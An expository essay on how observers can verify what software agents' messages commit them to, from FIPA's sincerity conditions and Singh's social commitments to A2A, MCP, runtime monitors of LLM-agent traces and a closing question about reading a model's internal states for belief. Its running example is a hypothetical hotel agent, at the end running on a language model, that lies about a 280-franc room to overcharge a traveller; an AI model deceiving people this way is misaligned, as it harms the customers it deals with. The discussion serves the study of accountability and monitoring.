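An observer can check a price quote only after somebody has decided what the quote commits the sender to. In a position statement collected in *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2013), Singh pointed out that a price quote may be the last price at which something sold, as on a stock market, or a firm offer, as in a shop. He concluded that each community of users has to define its own messages.

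Suppose an online hotel market treats a quote as a conditional promise. If the traveller's assistant accepts within 15 minutes, the hotel's agent must confirm a booking at the quoted price within 15 minutes of the acceptance. An observer keeps the following record.

| Time | Event | Effect on the hotel's agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | It quotes 280 francs for a double on Friday night | It owes a booking at 280 if the assistant accepts by 10:15 |
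| 10:06 | The assistant accepts | It owes the booking by 10:21 |
| 10:09 | It sends a confirmation at 450 francs | None, since this is not the booking it owes |
| 10:21 | No confirmation at 280 has arrived | It is in breach |

In Fornara and Colombetti (2002), a commitment is conditional until the assistant accepts, then active, and finally either fulfilled or violated.

Anyone with this record and the market's rules will reach the same verdict, without seeing either program or having a theory of belief. The hotel's agent is in breach whether it quoted 280 francs as bait or another traveller took the last cheap double at 10:05, unless the rules excuse the second case.

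Singh's observer can be one of the participating agents, but what that agent can prove depends on which messages it sees. Venkatraman and Singh's *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols* shows this with a fish auction. The auctioneer announces a price and commits to sell if exactly one bidder says yes. A bidder who says yes commits to buy. If the winning bidder backs out, the auctioneer can prove the breach from its own messages. A bidder who says yes and gets no fish usually can't prove a breach, because someone else may have said yes too, which releases the auctioneer. The bidders can solve this by pooling their records. The method assumes that messages arrive reliably and that nobody forges their timestamps, so a market with dishonest members would need some way to certify its logs.

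### What an observer can and cannot check

Singh listed verifiability among the advantages of the social semantics, but said that it comes in different levels. An observer can test an objective commitment by challenging the alleged fact. Testing a subjective commitment means inferring the agent's beliefs and intentions, which Singh considered unreliable, so he conceded that the subjective part of the meaning "cannot be used in open environments". Of the three commitments, only the subjective one is directly about sincerity, so the semantics still obliges the sender to be sincere but doesn't make sincerity any easier to check.

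A record can still expose some lies. Guillaume Muller and Laurent Vercouter described one method in a paper for *Second International Workshop on Logic and Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (edited by van der Hoek, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2004). They treated sincerity as an obligation and had agents collect one another's observations of a suspect's messages. Two assistants that received contradictory messages from the hotel's agent can then discover the contradiction by comparing the messages, although they may never learn which one was the lie.

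The objective commitment also needs some changes before an observer can check it. Singh's formula for a promise requires only that p eventually come about, with no deadline. The debtor can keep replying that it will fulfill the promise later, so no finite record can show that the promise was broken. The exception is a promise that has become impossible to keep, such as one to provide a room for Friday night once Friday night is over. Alberti added explicit deadlines in *A Computational Logic-based System for Specification and Verification of Agent Interaction*. In one of the paper's examples, Alice promises at time 10 to give Bob an umbrella if it starts raining. The rain starts at 15 and the rules allow ten units of time, so she must hand over the umbrella by 25. If she does so at 22, she has kept her promise.

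A promise *not* to do something has the opposite problem. If an agent promises never to pass on a traveller's card number, an observer can prove a breach from one leak but can't prove from any finite record that the agent will keep its promise.

An observer also has to find out whether the promised events happened. Venkatraman and Singh modelled the delivery of the fish and the payment as messages, so both are recorded automatically. In a real market, a message saying that the fish has arrived can be false. Their rules also release the buyer from paying if the fish is spoiled, and somebody has to inspect the fish to determine that.

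This difficulty is greater for "inform", because the content can be about anything. Alberti's rule makes the sender responsible to the receiver for the truth of the content, but Alberti asked who should verify it and suggested an impartial authority with enough knowledge to decide. If no such authority exists, Alberti thought the only option was probably to attach no expectation to an "inform" and let receivers judge whom to trust. Singh also relied on an authority for some claims, such as a sender's claim to have the power to make an appointment or open an auction. The context group would supply this authority, typically through a leader, whom the members might elect.

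To check a claim such as "there is no double room under 300 francs", the authority would need the hotel's booking records as they stood when the agent sent the message. If the hotel keeps those records itself, it can alter them. A sign in the lobby offering doubles at 280 francs is good evidence against the claim, but only travellers who have already arrived can see it.

### The weather agent and the umbrella seller again

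The weather agent and the umbrella seller's agent show what the three commitments can distinguish. Both announced rain on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and only Friday's report was false. We assume that each agent sent all three messages to the same assistant.

| Commitment | Weather service's agent | Umbrella seller's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Objective: it is raining | Broken on Friday | Broken on Friday |
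| Subjective: the sender believes it | Kept on all three days | Broken on all three days |
| Practical, in English: the sender has reason to know it | Arguably kept on all three days | Broken on all three days |
| Practical, as a formula | Broken on all three days | Broken on all three days |

The two versions of the practical commitment differ because the formula is stricter than the English. The formula requires the content to be true whenever the sender sends this message, both then and in all similar situations. Friday's false report therefore also breaks the practical commitments that came with the true reports on Monday and Wednesday. This requirement is close to Wooldridge's rule that a sender must know what it sends, and the honest agent fails both for the same reason.

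An observer with the weather records can check the objective commitment and find breaches of the formula, but the results are the same for both agents. The subjective commitment and the English version of the practical commitment do distinguish the agents. But to apply them, the observer would need to know that one agent had a rain sensor and the other a count of umbrellas, and this information is not in the messages.

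The objective commitment still improves on Wooldridge's rule in one respect. It makes the weather agent responsible only for the false report, not for the two true reports it could not have been certain about.

### Checks with the program and without it

According to Alberti, Guerin and Pitt's framework distinguishes three types of check.

| What the check establishes | When | What the tester needs |
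|---|---|---|
| The agent will always comply | Before the run | The agent's program |
| The agent's observed behaviour complies | During the run | The record of messages and other visible events |
| The rules have some desired property, provided that the agents follow them | Before the run | The rules |

Venkatraman and Singh pointed out that a check made during a run, like the one on the hotel's price quote, can show that an agent's construction is faulty but never that it is correct. An agent that honours every quote today may behave differently when the hotel is nearly full.

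To rule that out, a tester needs the program. The program is more useful to the tester when messages are defined by commitments than under FIPA's definitions, because the tester no longer has to find beliefs in it. The tester asks whether the agent can ever quote a price, receive an acceptance in time and fail to confirm the booking. This question is well defined for a program in any language, although no procedure can answer it for every program. The answer also depends on the agent's surroundings, such as whether another traveller can take the last room between the quote and the acceptance. Alberti set this kind of check aside because the programs in an open system are generally unavailable.

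The rules can be checked without the agents' programs or a record of what the agents did. Before opening, the market could try to prove that every traveller who accepts a quote in time ends up with either a booking or a recorded breach by the hotel. Such a proof would help travellers decide whether to use the market, but it wouldn't show which hotels keep their promises.

All of this concerns objective commitments. A tester who wants to check the subjective one still faces the attribution problem.

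### From sincerity to answerability

Under Singh's objective commitment, it does not matter to the traveller who paid 450 francs whether the hotel's agent lied or used an old price list. The agent said it had no double under 300 francs when there was one at 280, so the hotel is responsible for the 170-franc difference. The record contains the message, so it can also show whether the assistant misread it.

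A lie and an honest mistake therefore break the same objective commitment, while an insincere message that happens to be true, like the umbrella seller's report on Monday, doesn't break it. An observer who checks objective commitments learns whether agents keep the commitments their messages create, but not whether they are sincere. In 1998, Singh listed rules that a seller might have to follow, and used the label "sincerity" for a rule that the seller quote the same price to different buyers within a set period. Anyone can check this by comparing quotes, but a seller could follow the rule while misleading every buyer in the same way.

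Supporters of commitments say that a standard only needs to make agents answerable. In a collection by Chopra and colleagues, Amit Chopra argued that a commitment expresses a social expectation, and that an agent that fails to meet it does not comply. Whether an agent keeps its commitments depends on its internal design, and what happens to one that doesn't is a separate question for institutions. Pınar Yolum wrote in the same collection that agents should be accountable for their actions, and that any formalism without a way to check compliance is "practically useless".

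By then most researchers on agent communication held this view. All nine contributors agreed that definitions for open systems must rest on social notions, not mental ones, and that commitment is an important one. According to two of them, Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis, FIPA itself had asked around 2001 for proposals based on publicly accessible factors, but it kept its mentalistic definitions. Course slides by Singh (2018), in *Service-Oriented Computing*, still describe compliance as "impossible under mentalism".

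The contributors disagreed about how much commitments explain. Frank Dignum objected that they are "just shifting the problem to another place". An observer can determine which commitments a message creates, but nobody has defined how an agent's commitments affect its behaviour. *Logical formalization of social commitments* similarly objects that commitments are unrelated to the agents' reasoning. With FIPA's definitions, a program could at least work out which message would produce the belief it wanted in the receiver. With Singh's definitions, Harry can work out what Sally will owe him if she answers his question about the rain, but not whether he should expect her to answer or believe her if she does.

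Chopra's reply answers this objection as far as conformance is concerned. A sales contract is useful because it establishes who is at fault if the goods don't arrive, even though it doesn't predict whether the seller will deliver. But the definitions of messages therefore can't make agents trustworthy by themselves. Suppose that the hotel gains 170 francs from each false message about its rooms, travellers catch one in ten, and the hotel has to repay the money whenever they do. Lying remains profitable on average unless the market also sets and collects a fine of more than 1,530 francs for each false message caught. An honest hotel with an out-of-date price list will have to pay the fine too, and it may respond by updating the list more often or by making fewer claims.

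Jones and Artikis doubted that asserting something creates a commitment. They accepted that an assertion ought to be true, but only in the sense that meat ought to be ready after 90 minutes in the oven. In their view, the function of an assertion is to be a reliable sign of how things are. A false assertion fails in that function, but the speaker need not have broken an obligation to anybody. Singh replied that they were considering only one type of commitment, which leaves room for a commitment to a claim as well as a commitment to act.

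The disagreement may not matter much for a market, because its members can agree to treat false statements as breaches whether or not false assertions are breaches in general. But Jones and Artikis's account fits the weather agent better. Its sensor gave a wrong reading on Friday, and commuters would probably rather have the service fix the sensor than compensate them. With the umbrella seller, they would want to stop listening altogether. To choose between these responses, they need to know why the report was false, which they can't learn from the finding of a breach.

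Commitments are also least useful when receivers can't check the facts, which is when sincerity matters most. A traveller may ask a booking agent which of two hotels it considers better for a quiet weekend. If the agent names one, its message reports its own belief, so even the objective commitment has the form C(x, y, xBp). The market can require agents to send promises instead of reports of their intentions, but a promise can't replace the opinion the traveller asked for. If the agent named the hotel that pays it a higher commission, the traveller might have a pleasant stay and never find out that the agent considered the other hotel better.

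## Can beliefs and intentions stay in the definition if they are made public?

A message that gives the sender's own opinion, such as which of two hotels it considers better, needs some notion of belief in its definition. Several researchers kept beliefs and intentions in their accounts of messages but tried not to depend on what happens inside the sender. One proposal moved beliefs and intentions into non-binding advice for programmers. Others kept them in the binding definitions but changed what the terms refer to. In these accounts, a message determines what its sender has publicly presented itself as believing, which anyone who saw the messages can work out.

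### A message's place in an exchange

In *A Protocol-Based Semantics for an Agent Communication Language*, Pitt and Mamdani (1999) argued that mental attitudes are a poor basis for defining messages. They instead used protocols, which are rules about who may send what, and when. Mental attitudes then only link what an agent "thinks" about a message's content to what it "does" in response. Pitt and Mamdani also separated two kinds of specification that FIPA's annex had blurred together: normative ones, which bind every agent, and informative ones, which describe how a particular kind of agent might work.

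Suppose the online hotel market adopts a simple protocol for yes-or-no questions:

| Message just sent | Who goes next | What it may send |
|---|---|---|
| "Is φ true?" | The agent that received the question | "inform φ", "inform not φ" or "refuse" |
| Any of these replies | Either agent | A new question |

A traveller's assistant asks a hotel's agent whether there is a double room under 300 francs. An observer with the log can tell whether the agent sent one of the permitted replies. The standard's requirements do not cover how the agent chooses its reply, though the informative part might suggest looking in the belief store and refusing if it contains no answer. An agent could follow this advice or instead deny having cheap rooms whenever business is slow, and it would comply with the standard either way.

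The protocol fills a gap that Dignum saw in commitments, since the assistant now knows that it should get a reply. But it leaves out most of what the reply means. "Inform φ" and "inform not φ" have the same place in the exchange, because both may follow the question and both end it. If that place were a message's whole binding meaning, "yes" and "no" would bind agents in the same way. They would differ only in what agents think and do about the content, which is not binding.

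### Beliefs on the public record

Gaudou, Herzig and Longin (2006), in *Grounding and the expression of belief*, kept belief in the binding definition. They drew on Moore's paradox, the puzzle that "It is raining and I don't believe it" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. Asserting that it is raining publicly expresses the belief that it is, even if the speaker is lying and doesn't have that belief.

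The formula G_K φ means that φ is grounded for group K, so the group publicly treats φ as established. For a group of one, G is the ordinary belief operator B. The useful combination is G_K B_i φ, which means that it is public within K that agent i believes φ. This doesn't imply anything about what i privately believes.

In their example, agent 0 believes that agent 2 is smart, but tells agent 1 in private that 2 is not. It is now public between 0 and 1 that 0 believes 2 is not smart. If 1 openly agrees, the two have also established that 2 is not smart. Then 2 joins them, and 0 tells both that 2 is smart. If both agree, the three have established that 2 is smart. The logic allows all of this at once because each group has its own record.

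Here is their definition of "inform" for a single receiver, j, in the notation used for FIPA's version:

```
⟨i, inform(j, φ)⟩ in front of group K
Before: ¬G_K B_i φ ∧ ¬G_K ¬B_i φ ∧ ¬G_K B_j φ ∧ ¬G_K ¬B_j φ
After:  G_K B_i φ ∧ G_K I_i B_j φ ∧ G_K B_i ¬B_j φ
```

Before Sally tells Harry that it is raining, it must not be public whether either of them believes it. Afterwards, it is public that she believes it, that she intends Harry to believe it, and that she thinks he doesn't believe it yet.

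FIPA made Sally's belief a precondition. In this definition, the preconditions don't mention her private beliefs, and her *expressed* belief is an effect of the message. She meets the definition whether or not she is lying. Harry may privately think she has lied, but Gaudou and colleagues held that he can't deny she has committed herself to the belief. She also can't inform him later in the same conversation that it is dry, because it is already public that she doesn't believe that.

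*A New Semantics for the FIPA Agent Communication Language based on Social Attitudes* (2006), a related paper by Gaudou, Herzig, Longin and Nickles, used the same logic of grounding and called its semantics "fully verifiable". The claim is fair for access and attribution, because the messages themselves create the public beliefs, but it depends on everyone in the group perceiving each message correctly, which Gaudou and colleagues assumed. The computational problem remains, because a tester has to work out what the record implies. Like FIPA's, the logic also holds a simple agent to everything its statements imply, but two testers would at least agree on whether the agent had contradicted itself.

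FIPA's properties entitled Harry to conclude that Sally believes what she told him. He can now infer only that she has presented herself as believing it.

Making the conditions public fixes one oddity of FIPA's "inform". Sally can now tell Harry that it is raining even though she knows he has read a forecast, provided he hasn't said what he thinks. The agents that agreed on $5 still can't repeat the price, since their beliefs about it are already public. Gaudou and colleagues also proved that no agent can inform a group that the group has established something. This stops the hotel's agent from creating a deal by announcing "we have agreed on 450", but it also forbids a truthful reminder of a deal.

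The definition also introduces an odd restriction. If Harry says he has no idea whether it is raining, Sally may not inform him that it is. His statement makes it public that he doesn't believe it is raining, so the last precondition fails. Gaudou and colleagues intended this condition to separate informing from convincing, but someone who has no view doesn't need convincing. It would be enough to require that Harry hasn't said that it isn't raining.

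Nickles, Fischer and Weiß (2006) developed a very similar idea in *Communication Attitudes*. They described agents by their "ostensible" beliefs and intentions, which an observer derives from the agents' communication and revises as it continues. They wanted to keep the advantages of describing agents in mental terms without speculating about what goes on inside them. *Computational opinions* makes the stronger claim that such opinions are the only publicly visible kind of knowledge in an open system. An agent always holds an ostensible belief *facing* another agent, so the umbrella seller's agent can hold different ones facing different customers. Gaudou and colleagues translated "a holds the ostensible belief φ facing b" as "it is public between a and b that a believes φ". They showed that one of Nickles and colleagues' axioms, which rules out contradictory ostensible beliefs facing the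 same agent, then becomes a theorem of their own logic.

### Beliefs that belong to a role

Gaudou and colleagues left the question of how the public record changes over time for later work. For example, an agent that reports rain needs a way to say an hour later that the rain has stopped.

*FIPA Communicative Acts in Defeasible Logic* (Boella, Governatori and colleagues, 2007) adds times to messages and beliefs and lets agents retract what they have said. It attaches public beliefs and goals to the role an agent plays in a dialogue and keeps them separate from the agent's own. When the hotel's agent informs the assistant that the hotel has no cheap double rooms, the agent's role believes this without exception. The agent itself is assumed by default to believe it too, but that assumption is dropped if the assistant's role believes that the agent is insincere.

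Unlike FIPA's Property 5, this lets an observer suspect a lie. It also makes the assumption of sincerity explicit, so a community can change it. Boella and colleagues suggested reversing the default for negotiation and persuasion, where cooperation is less likely. Another of their rules for persuasion treats silence as consent, so that a hearer publicly believes whatever it doesn't challenge. If a traveller's assistant said nothing when the hotel's agent denied having cheap rooms, the assistant would publicly believe the denial.

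They also addressed the computational problem. Inference in basic defeasible logic, the logic of rules with exceptions, takes time proportional to the size of the rule set, and they designed their extension to keep inference that fast.

Their rule for retraction may be too generous. It withdraws the original "inform" and everything that followed from it, so the hotel's agent could retract its denial after the traveller had paid 450 francs. The fact that the agent made the denial would remain, but the market would need another rule to hold the agent responsible for the consequences.

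### Beliefs that an institution records

Adam, Louis and Demolombe (2008), in *Formalising the institutional interpretation of actions in an extended BDI logics*, made the record official with an operator D_s φ, which means that institution s recognises φ as true. An institution can be a country's law, a contract between two firms or the rules of a game, and the same act can count differently in each. For example, a salesman's offer of a very low price to a client binds his company under the rules of trading, but the company's own rules may forbid him to sell at a loss and make him liable to a sanction.

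D_s B_i φ is a "ratified belief", meaning that institution s officially recognises that agent i believes φ. In one example, a client who sends a purchase order officially believes that it has the supplier's catalogue, so it can't later pretend not to know the prices. If it didn't have the catalogue, it owes the supplier $100. For a contract between two firms, Adam and colleagues also suggested a rule against self-contradiction:

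```
D_s B_i φ ⇒ D_s O B_i φ
```

O stands for "it is obligatory that", so an agent that officially believes φ is officially obliged to believe it. This brings the sincerity condition back as a duty. Adam and colleagues accepted that nobody can check the belief directly and proposed judging the agent by its conduct. An agent that asserts the opposite of φ violates the obligation. They didn't think every institution would have such a rule.

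They also included private attitudes. Their definition of a declaration, such as a mayor's declaring two people married, has a precondition and an intended effect in FIPA's style, which an agent can use to decide whether to make the declaration. Separate conditions determine whether the speaker has permission to make it and whether it takes effect. Adam, Herzig, Longin and Louis applied this division more widely in *Unifying the intentional and institutional semantics of speech acts*, and implemented it in an extension of the JADE add-on for an industrial application that automates trade between businesses. A program can therefore still plan its messages by their effects on other agents' beliefs, as Cohen and Perrault wanted, while an observer judges it by the official record. However, the precondition and intended effect are no easier to verify than they were in FIPA's definitions.

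### One lie under each definition

Suppose the hotel's agent has a double room at 280 francs in its database, but when the assistant asks, it informs the assistant that there is no double under 300. For the definition based on public belief, assume the repaired condition, so that the agent may answer a question at all. For the institution, assume that the market officially attributes to every sender the belief it expresses and has the rule against self-contradiction.

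| Definition | Does the lie break a rule? | What the record shows | What if the agent later tells the same traveller about the room at 280? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | No | The question received a permitted reply | Permitted, if it answers a new question |
| Public belief | No | The agent has expressed the belief that there is no such room | Forbidden |
| Roles | No | The agent's role believes it, and by default so does the agent | The agent can retract its first message |
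| Institution | Yes, but nobody can check | Officially, the agent believes it | A violation |

No observer can detect the lie when the agent sends it. Under two of the definitions, an observer can detect a violation later, but the message that breaks the rule is the true one. An honest agent that corrects itself after finding an error in its price list is therefore in the same position as a liar that later tells the truth, and retraction helps both equally.

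These definitions do make bluffing riskier. If the traveller refuses to pay 450 francs and is about to look elsewhere, the hotel's agent would like to offer the room at 280. But it has already said that there isn't one, so it must either lose the sale or contradict its own record. An agent that expected this could have sent "refuse" instead of lying.

The risk is smaller if the agent offers the room to somebody else. The agent has a separate public record, or a separate role, in its conversation with a second traveller, so it may say the opposite there without breaking a rule. Under FIPA's logic, two contradictory messages sent at the same time would have proved that at least one was insincere. This check is not available under definitions that allow a different public belief for each audience. A market can restore it by keeping one register for all its conversations.

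### Is a public belief just a commitment?

Whether a public belief is a commitment depends on what "commitment" means. The argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe used the word for positions that a speaker has taken in a discussion, and a public belief is a commitment in this sense. Gaudou and colleagues defined these commitments in their own terms. An agent that asserts φ has the commitment G_K B_i φ, which means that it is public that the agent believes φ. An agent that merely concedes φ has the weaker commitment G_K ¬B_i ¬φ, which means that it is public that the agent doesn't believe φ is false.

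Singh's social commitments differ in that an agent can break one by failing to make its content true, as the hotel's agent did when it failed to confirm the booking at its quoted price. Boella and colleagues define a proposal as informing the other agent of a conditional goal. Once the assistant accepts, the hotel's role has the goal of making the booking at 280, but their rules for proposals don't make it a violation if the booking never comes. Gaudou and colleagues deliberately leave out such obligations. If one diner asks another whether they can pass the salt, a commitment-based account typically gives the second diner a conditional commitment to pass it. Gaudou and colleagues' account records that the first diner wants to know, or wants the salt, and doesn't try to determine what the second must do.

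For the same reason, a public belief can be false without anyone being at fault. An outdated price list is no excuse under Singh's objective commitment, but with public beliefs, the public record contains only the fact that the agent expressed a belief. Adam and colleagues could give the overcharged traveller a claim by adding an obligation, as in their example of a contract that requires a supplier to sell at the price it promises. But the claim would then rest on the contract rather than the public belief, and someone would still have to establish the facts, as with Singh's commitments.

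Public beliefs are more useful for opinions, where there may be no fact to check. If the booking agent says that it considers one hotel better for a quiet weekend, an observer can object if it tells the same traveller an hour later that it prefers the other. With a single register, the observer can also compare what the agent tells different travellers who want the same thing. This would expose an agent that recommends whichever hotel offers the highest commission that day, but not one that always recommends the same hotel because that hotel always pays it more, since its recommendations would be consistent.

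## What do agent systems in use check instead?

FIPA left conformance testing to further work in December 2002, but it had already tested whether agent platforms could work together. A platform is the software that runs agents and carries their messages. At FIPA meetings in 1999 and 2001, developers tested three of them, JADE, FIPA-OS and ZEUS, with one another. Poslad (2007) reports in *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction* that the platforms needed only minor changes to get the core functions working. FIPA's *Standard Status* (2001) also required developers to implement a specification successfully on more than one platform before it could become a standard.

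The most ambitious trial was Agentcities, an EU project that ran from 2001 to 2003, partly to test communication based on formal semantics. Nearly 150 agent systems joined its network. Its online test suite covered the main interoperability features of FIPA platforms, according to CORDIS, the EU's research information service, and developers improved their platforms as a result. But a platform can deliver every "inform" message correctly whether or not the agents running on it believe what they send.

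FIPA also had a committee on semantics. *Inform!* (2004), FIPA's newsletter, reported in June 2004 that the committee had resolved to draft its goals and a white paper, call for input and then write a work plan. In June 2005, FIPA became a standards committee of the IEEE, the engineers' association. When Poslad reviewed FIPA's work in 2007, its four working groups dealt with web services, communication with people, mobile agents and peer-to-peer networks, and the semantics committee's planned work seems to have stopped. Poslad described conformance testing against the formal semantics as "challenging in practice" and reported no such test.

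The standard itself did better among researchers than in business. In 2003, Poslad counted 80 projects that reported using it, and in 2007 still called its language the most widely used model for such systems. According to the newsletter, however, most platforms had not reached industrial grade and there had been no business use.

### What a FIPA platform did with a message

In Poslad's example, a customer's agent asks a hotel's agent to book a suite from 23 June to 23 September 2012. Ordinary FIPA software, such as JADE without the semantics add-on, handles the parts of this message as follows.

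| Part of the message | What the software does with it |
|---|---|
| Message type: request | Recognises it as one of FIPA's types |
| Sender and receiver | Delivers the message and addresses the reply |
| Protocol: FIPA-Request | Can track which replies may come next |
| Content language and vocabulary | Selects the code that decodes the content |
| Content: book a suite | Passes it to the hotel's own program |

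Under the FIPA-Request protocol, the hotel's agent may refuse or agree, and after agreeing it reports either a result or a failure. JADE supplies ready-made code for following this sequence, but programmers don't have to use it. JADE's test framework covers functions such as sending messages between platforms.

Labrou and Finin wrote in *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages* that using an ACL had come to mean parsing and queuing messages and following conventions for naming agents. The available libraries left the meaning of each message type to the application. According to Poslad, most application developers then ignored the formal definitions and gave each message an informal meaning based on its place in an agreed exchange. Developers in one EU project had found beliefs and intentions complex to build with, and often could not tell an agent's intentions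 from its desires, even with full access to code they had written themselves.

By 1999, Labrou and colleagues thought that semantics had "monopolized" the debate. There was still no service an agent could register with just by sending a message, so each project built its own system for naming and finding agents. They partly blamed the field's concern with semantic purity, including their own. The missing services can't fully explain what followed, because businesses stayed away even though FIPA did standardise a directory and a naming service. Labrou and colleagues also pointed out that no internet standards body had agent languages on its agenda. They recommended moving to web formats, and the protocols that now connect agents come from the web.

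### One booking in A2A

The newer protocols serve agents built on language models, which read and write ordinary text and choose which tools to call. Agent2Agent (A2A) lets agents from different makers assign each other tasks, while the Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A version 1.0 was finalized on 12 March 2026. A2A joined MCP at the foundation in August.

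The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* is for "independent, potentially opaque" agents, which should be able to cooperate without access to each other's internal state. A standard for such agents can hardly require them to hold particular beliefs. Suppose the traveller's assistant uses A2A to book a room with the hotel's agent, which again hides the fact that it has a double room at 280 francs.

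| Step | What happens | What A2A requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant fetches the hotel agent's "card" | A file giving its name, skills, address and login method |
| 2 | The assistant sends "A double for Friday under 300 francs, please" | A message made of text, data, files or links |
| 3 | The hotel's agent opens a task and marks it "working" | A reply that is either a message or a task |
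| 4 | It changes the task to "input-required" and writes "We have none under 300. Shall I book one at 450?" | A state from the permitted list |
| 5 | The assistant answers "Yes", giving the task's number | A message that refers to the task |
| 6 | The hotel's agent marks the task "completed" and attaches a confirmation | A final state, with the result as an "artifact" |

The hotel's agent could have answered step 2 with a plain message. A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task* reserves tasks for work that takes time or needs several exchanges. In *A2A protocol*, an example on Google's developer forum, a booking agent looks up a flight's status and replies with a message if the answer arrives before a timer runs out. Otherwise it opens a task and fills in the result later.

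The lie in step 4 breaks none of the requirements in the table. A2A has no "inform" or "request", so its messages have no label that could carry a condition on belief. Its task states come closest to FIPA's message types. "Rejected" resembles FIPA's "refuse", and "failed" resembles its "failure". FIPA's sincerity condition applied to "refuse" and "failure", whereas in A2A the agent doing the work sets the task's state itself. If the hotel's agent marks the task "completed" without reserving a room, the exchange is still well formed.

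The states don't amount to commitments either. An agent that has marked a task "working" may later mark it "failed", and A2A sets no deadline for finishing, so a task can stay "working" indefinitely. Singh's promise without a deadline has the same weakness. Finishing a task does have a consequence under the protocol. Under Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, for instance, a client that tries to subscribe to updates on a completed, failed, cancelled or rejected task gets an error. An observer can check compliance with that rule, the message format and the list of states from the messages alone.

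Without performatives, receivers again have to guess what kind of act a message performs. If the hotel's agent writes "Doubles are 280 on Friday", the assistant's language model must decide whether this is a firm offer or news. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, a paper from November 2025, argues that A2A and MCP have the same problem because they standardise the message envelope but leave the receiver's model to interpret ambiguous text.

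### What a signature proves

Version 1.0 of A2A also lets a client verify a signature on an agent's card, according to Agentic Portal's *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a software vendor's guide, says the signature helps the client check that nobody has altered the card. If the assistant trusts the hotel's key, it can conclude that the hotel published this card and that the address on it is genuine. This is useful to a traveller who wants 170 francs back and must first know whom to pursue.

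The signature doesn't establish that the agent has the skills listed on its card, or that anyone has inspected the program at the address. It also covers only the card, so to prove later that the hotel's agent denied having a cheap room, the assistant would need a signature on that message too, or a log that both sides trust.

MCP requires even less of a caller. Since 28 July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification has had no opening handshake and no sessions. Each request includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and clients "should" identify themselves. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, a client calls a search tool with the query "otters" and gives its name as "my-app", version 1.0. The client supplies this name itself, so proof of identity has to come from a separate login. Dropping sessions makes servers easier to run, because any copy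 of a server can answer any request. But without sessions, a client that wants to hold a server to an earlier answer should keep its own record.

An MCP tool can publish a schema, which describes the data the tool accepts and returns. Software can use the schema to check that a room's price is a number, but 280 and 450 both pass. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) calls this a guarantee about syntax and gives the example of a tool named "book_flight". The schema lists the tool's inputs, but nothing in MCP ensures that the calling agent understands what the tool will do.

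MCP's developers can require tests because the standard's rules concern requests and responses that a tester can see. According to MCP Directory's *MCP 2026-07-28*, a proposed addition to the standard now needs matching scenarios in a conformance suite before it becomes final. FIPA set no such condition for new message types.

### Are schemas and logs enough?

The case for stopping there is stronger than it was in the 1990s. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) points out that natural language can express nuances that no formal ACL can encode, and saves developers from designing and sharing a protocol and vocabulary. A language model can also usually tell a question from an order, so it has less use for a label on the message than a program that could only match symbols. Marro (2025), who has written with Wooldridge on what today's agents can learn from older ones, still argued that languages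 built on fixed vocabularies fit the new agents poorly.

Logs can also be used to check more complex rules. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) writes an agent's obligations as logical formulas about its trace, the record of its messages, tool calls and results. The monitor does not use the model's reasoning. The simplest rules apply to a single call. Others depend on data from earlier in the trace, such as where the agent got the details of the person it is about to pay, or on how long ago an earlier event happened. Such a rule could allow the traveller's assistant to pay only an account that it had looked up from a trusted source during the same booking. The study applied its monitors to recorded runs from two benchmarks, so it tested whether they detect violations, not whether they would prevent them in a live system.

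This method can't check rules about the meaning of free text. The monitor can establish that the assistant paid 450 francs to the right hotel, but not that the hotel's agent denied having a cheaper room, because the denial is an English sentence. Somebody has to read the sentence and decide what it claims or promises. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a study of agents that promise what they cannot deliver, relied on a checker to identify failures. The checker's mistakes make the absolute failure rates less reliable, although comparisons between the experimental conditions don't depend on those rates being accurate. Singh's observer didn't have to interpret free text, because the type of the message determined the commitment.

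Logs are therefore enough to check rules about what agents do, but the meaning of a promise is still open to interpretation. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026) notes that many modern approaches prefer a social semantics. Several recent projects try to provide a social semantics for language-model agents.

*GenCoord* (2026) actually ran the checks. Two agents, each with private information, propose paths through a shared environment. The software parses each model's text into a proposal, or records that it could not, and then combines the proposals into a commitment or gives a reason for not doing so. A verifier checks whether the agents carry out the commitment. This works because the verifier can see the full state of the environment, which the agents can't. A hotel market has no such verifier unless the operator can see every hotel's booking records.

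*G2CP* (2026) replaces free text between agents with operations on a shared graph of facts. Because messages refer to the same numbered items in the graph, two agents can't mean different rooms by the same words. This prevents misunderstandings like the one about the bathtub, but an agent can still make a false statement about the right room.

*Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) argues that bringing back a fixed list of message types would not be enough, because the effect of a message depends on the sender's role. For example, a football referee can make something a foul by saying "foul", but a player cannot. The toolsuite therefore helps programmers build agents around a protocol written for their own application.

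*The Civilization Framework* (2026) lists further attempts, including protocol documents that the agents negotiate themselves and certificates for commitments. It objects that even in the most developed of the commitment-based systems, agents make commitments to each other, which leaves open who is responsible for honouring them. The hotel's software has no money, so establishing that it owes 170 francs helps the traveller only if the hotel has accepted responsibility for what its agent promises.

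A market could add much of this to A2A without waiting for a new standard, because version 1.0 lets an agent declare that it requires an extension. The hotel market might require one that gives every price quote separate fields for the room, date, price and expiry time. An observer could then check the quotes in the task's log against the market's rule. If the traveller asked which of two hotels would be quieter, the agent would still answer in ordinary text, and the extension would have no field for whether the agent believed its answer.

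## Can a language model's internal states show whether it believes what it says?

Suppose the hotel's agent in the A2A booking runs on a language model. Its instructions mention a double room at 280 francs, but it writes "We have none under 300." The company that runs the model can read every number the model computed while producing that sentence, and could look for a belief in those numbers.

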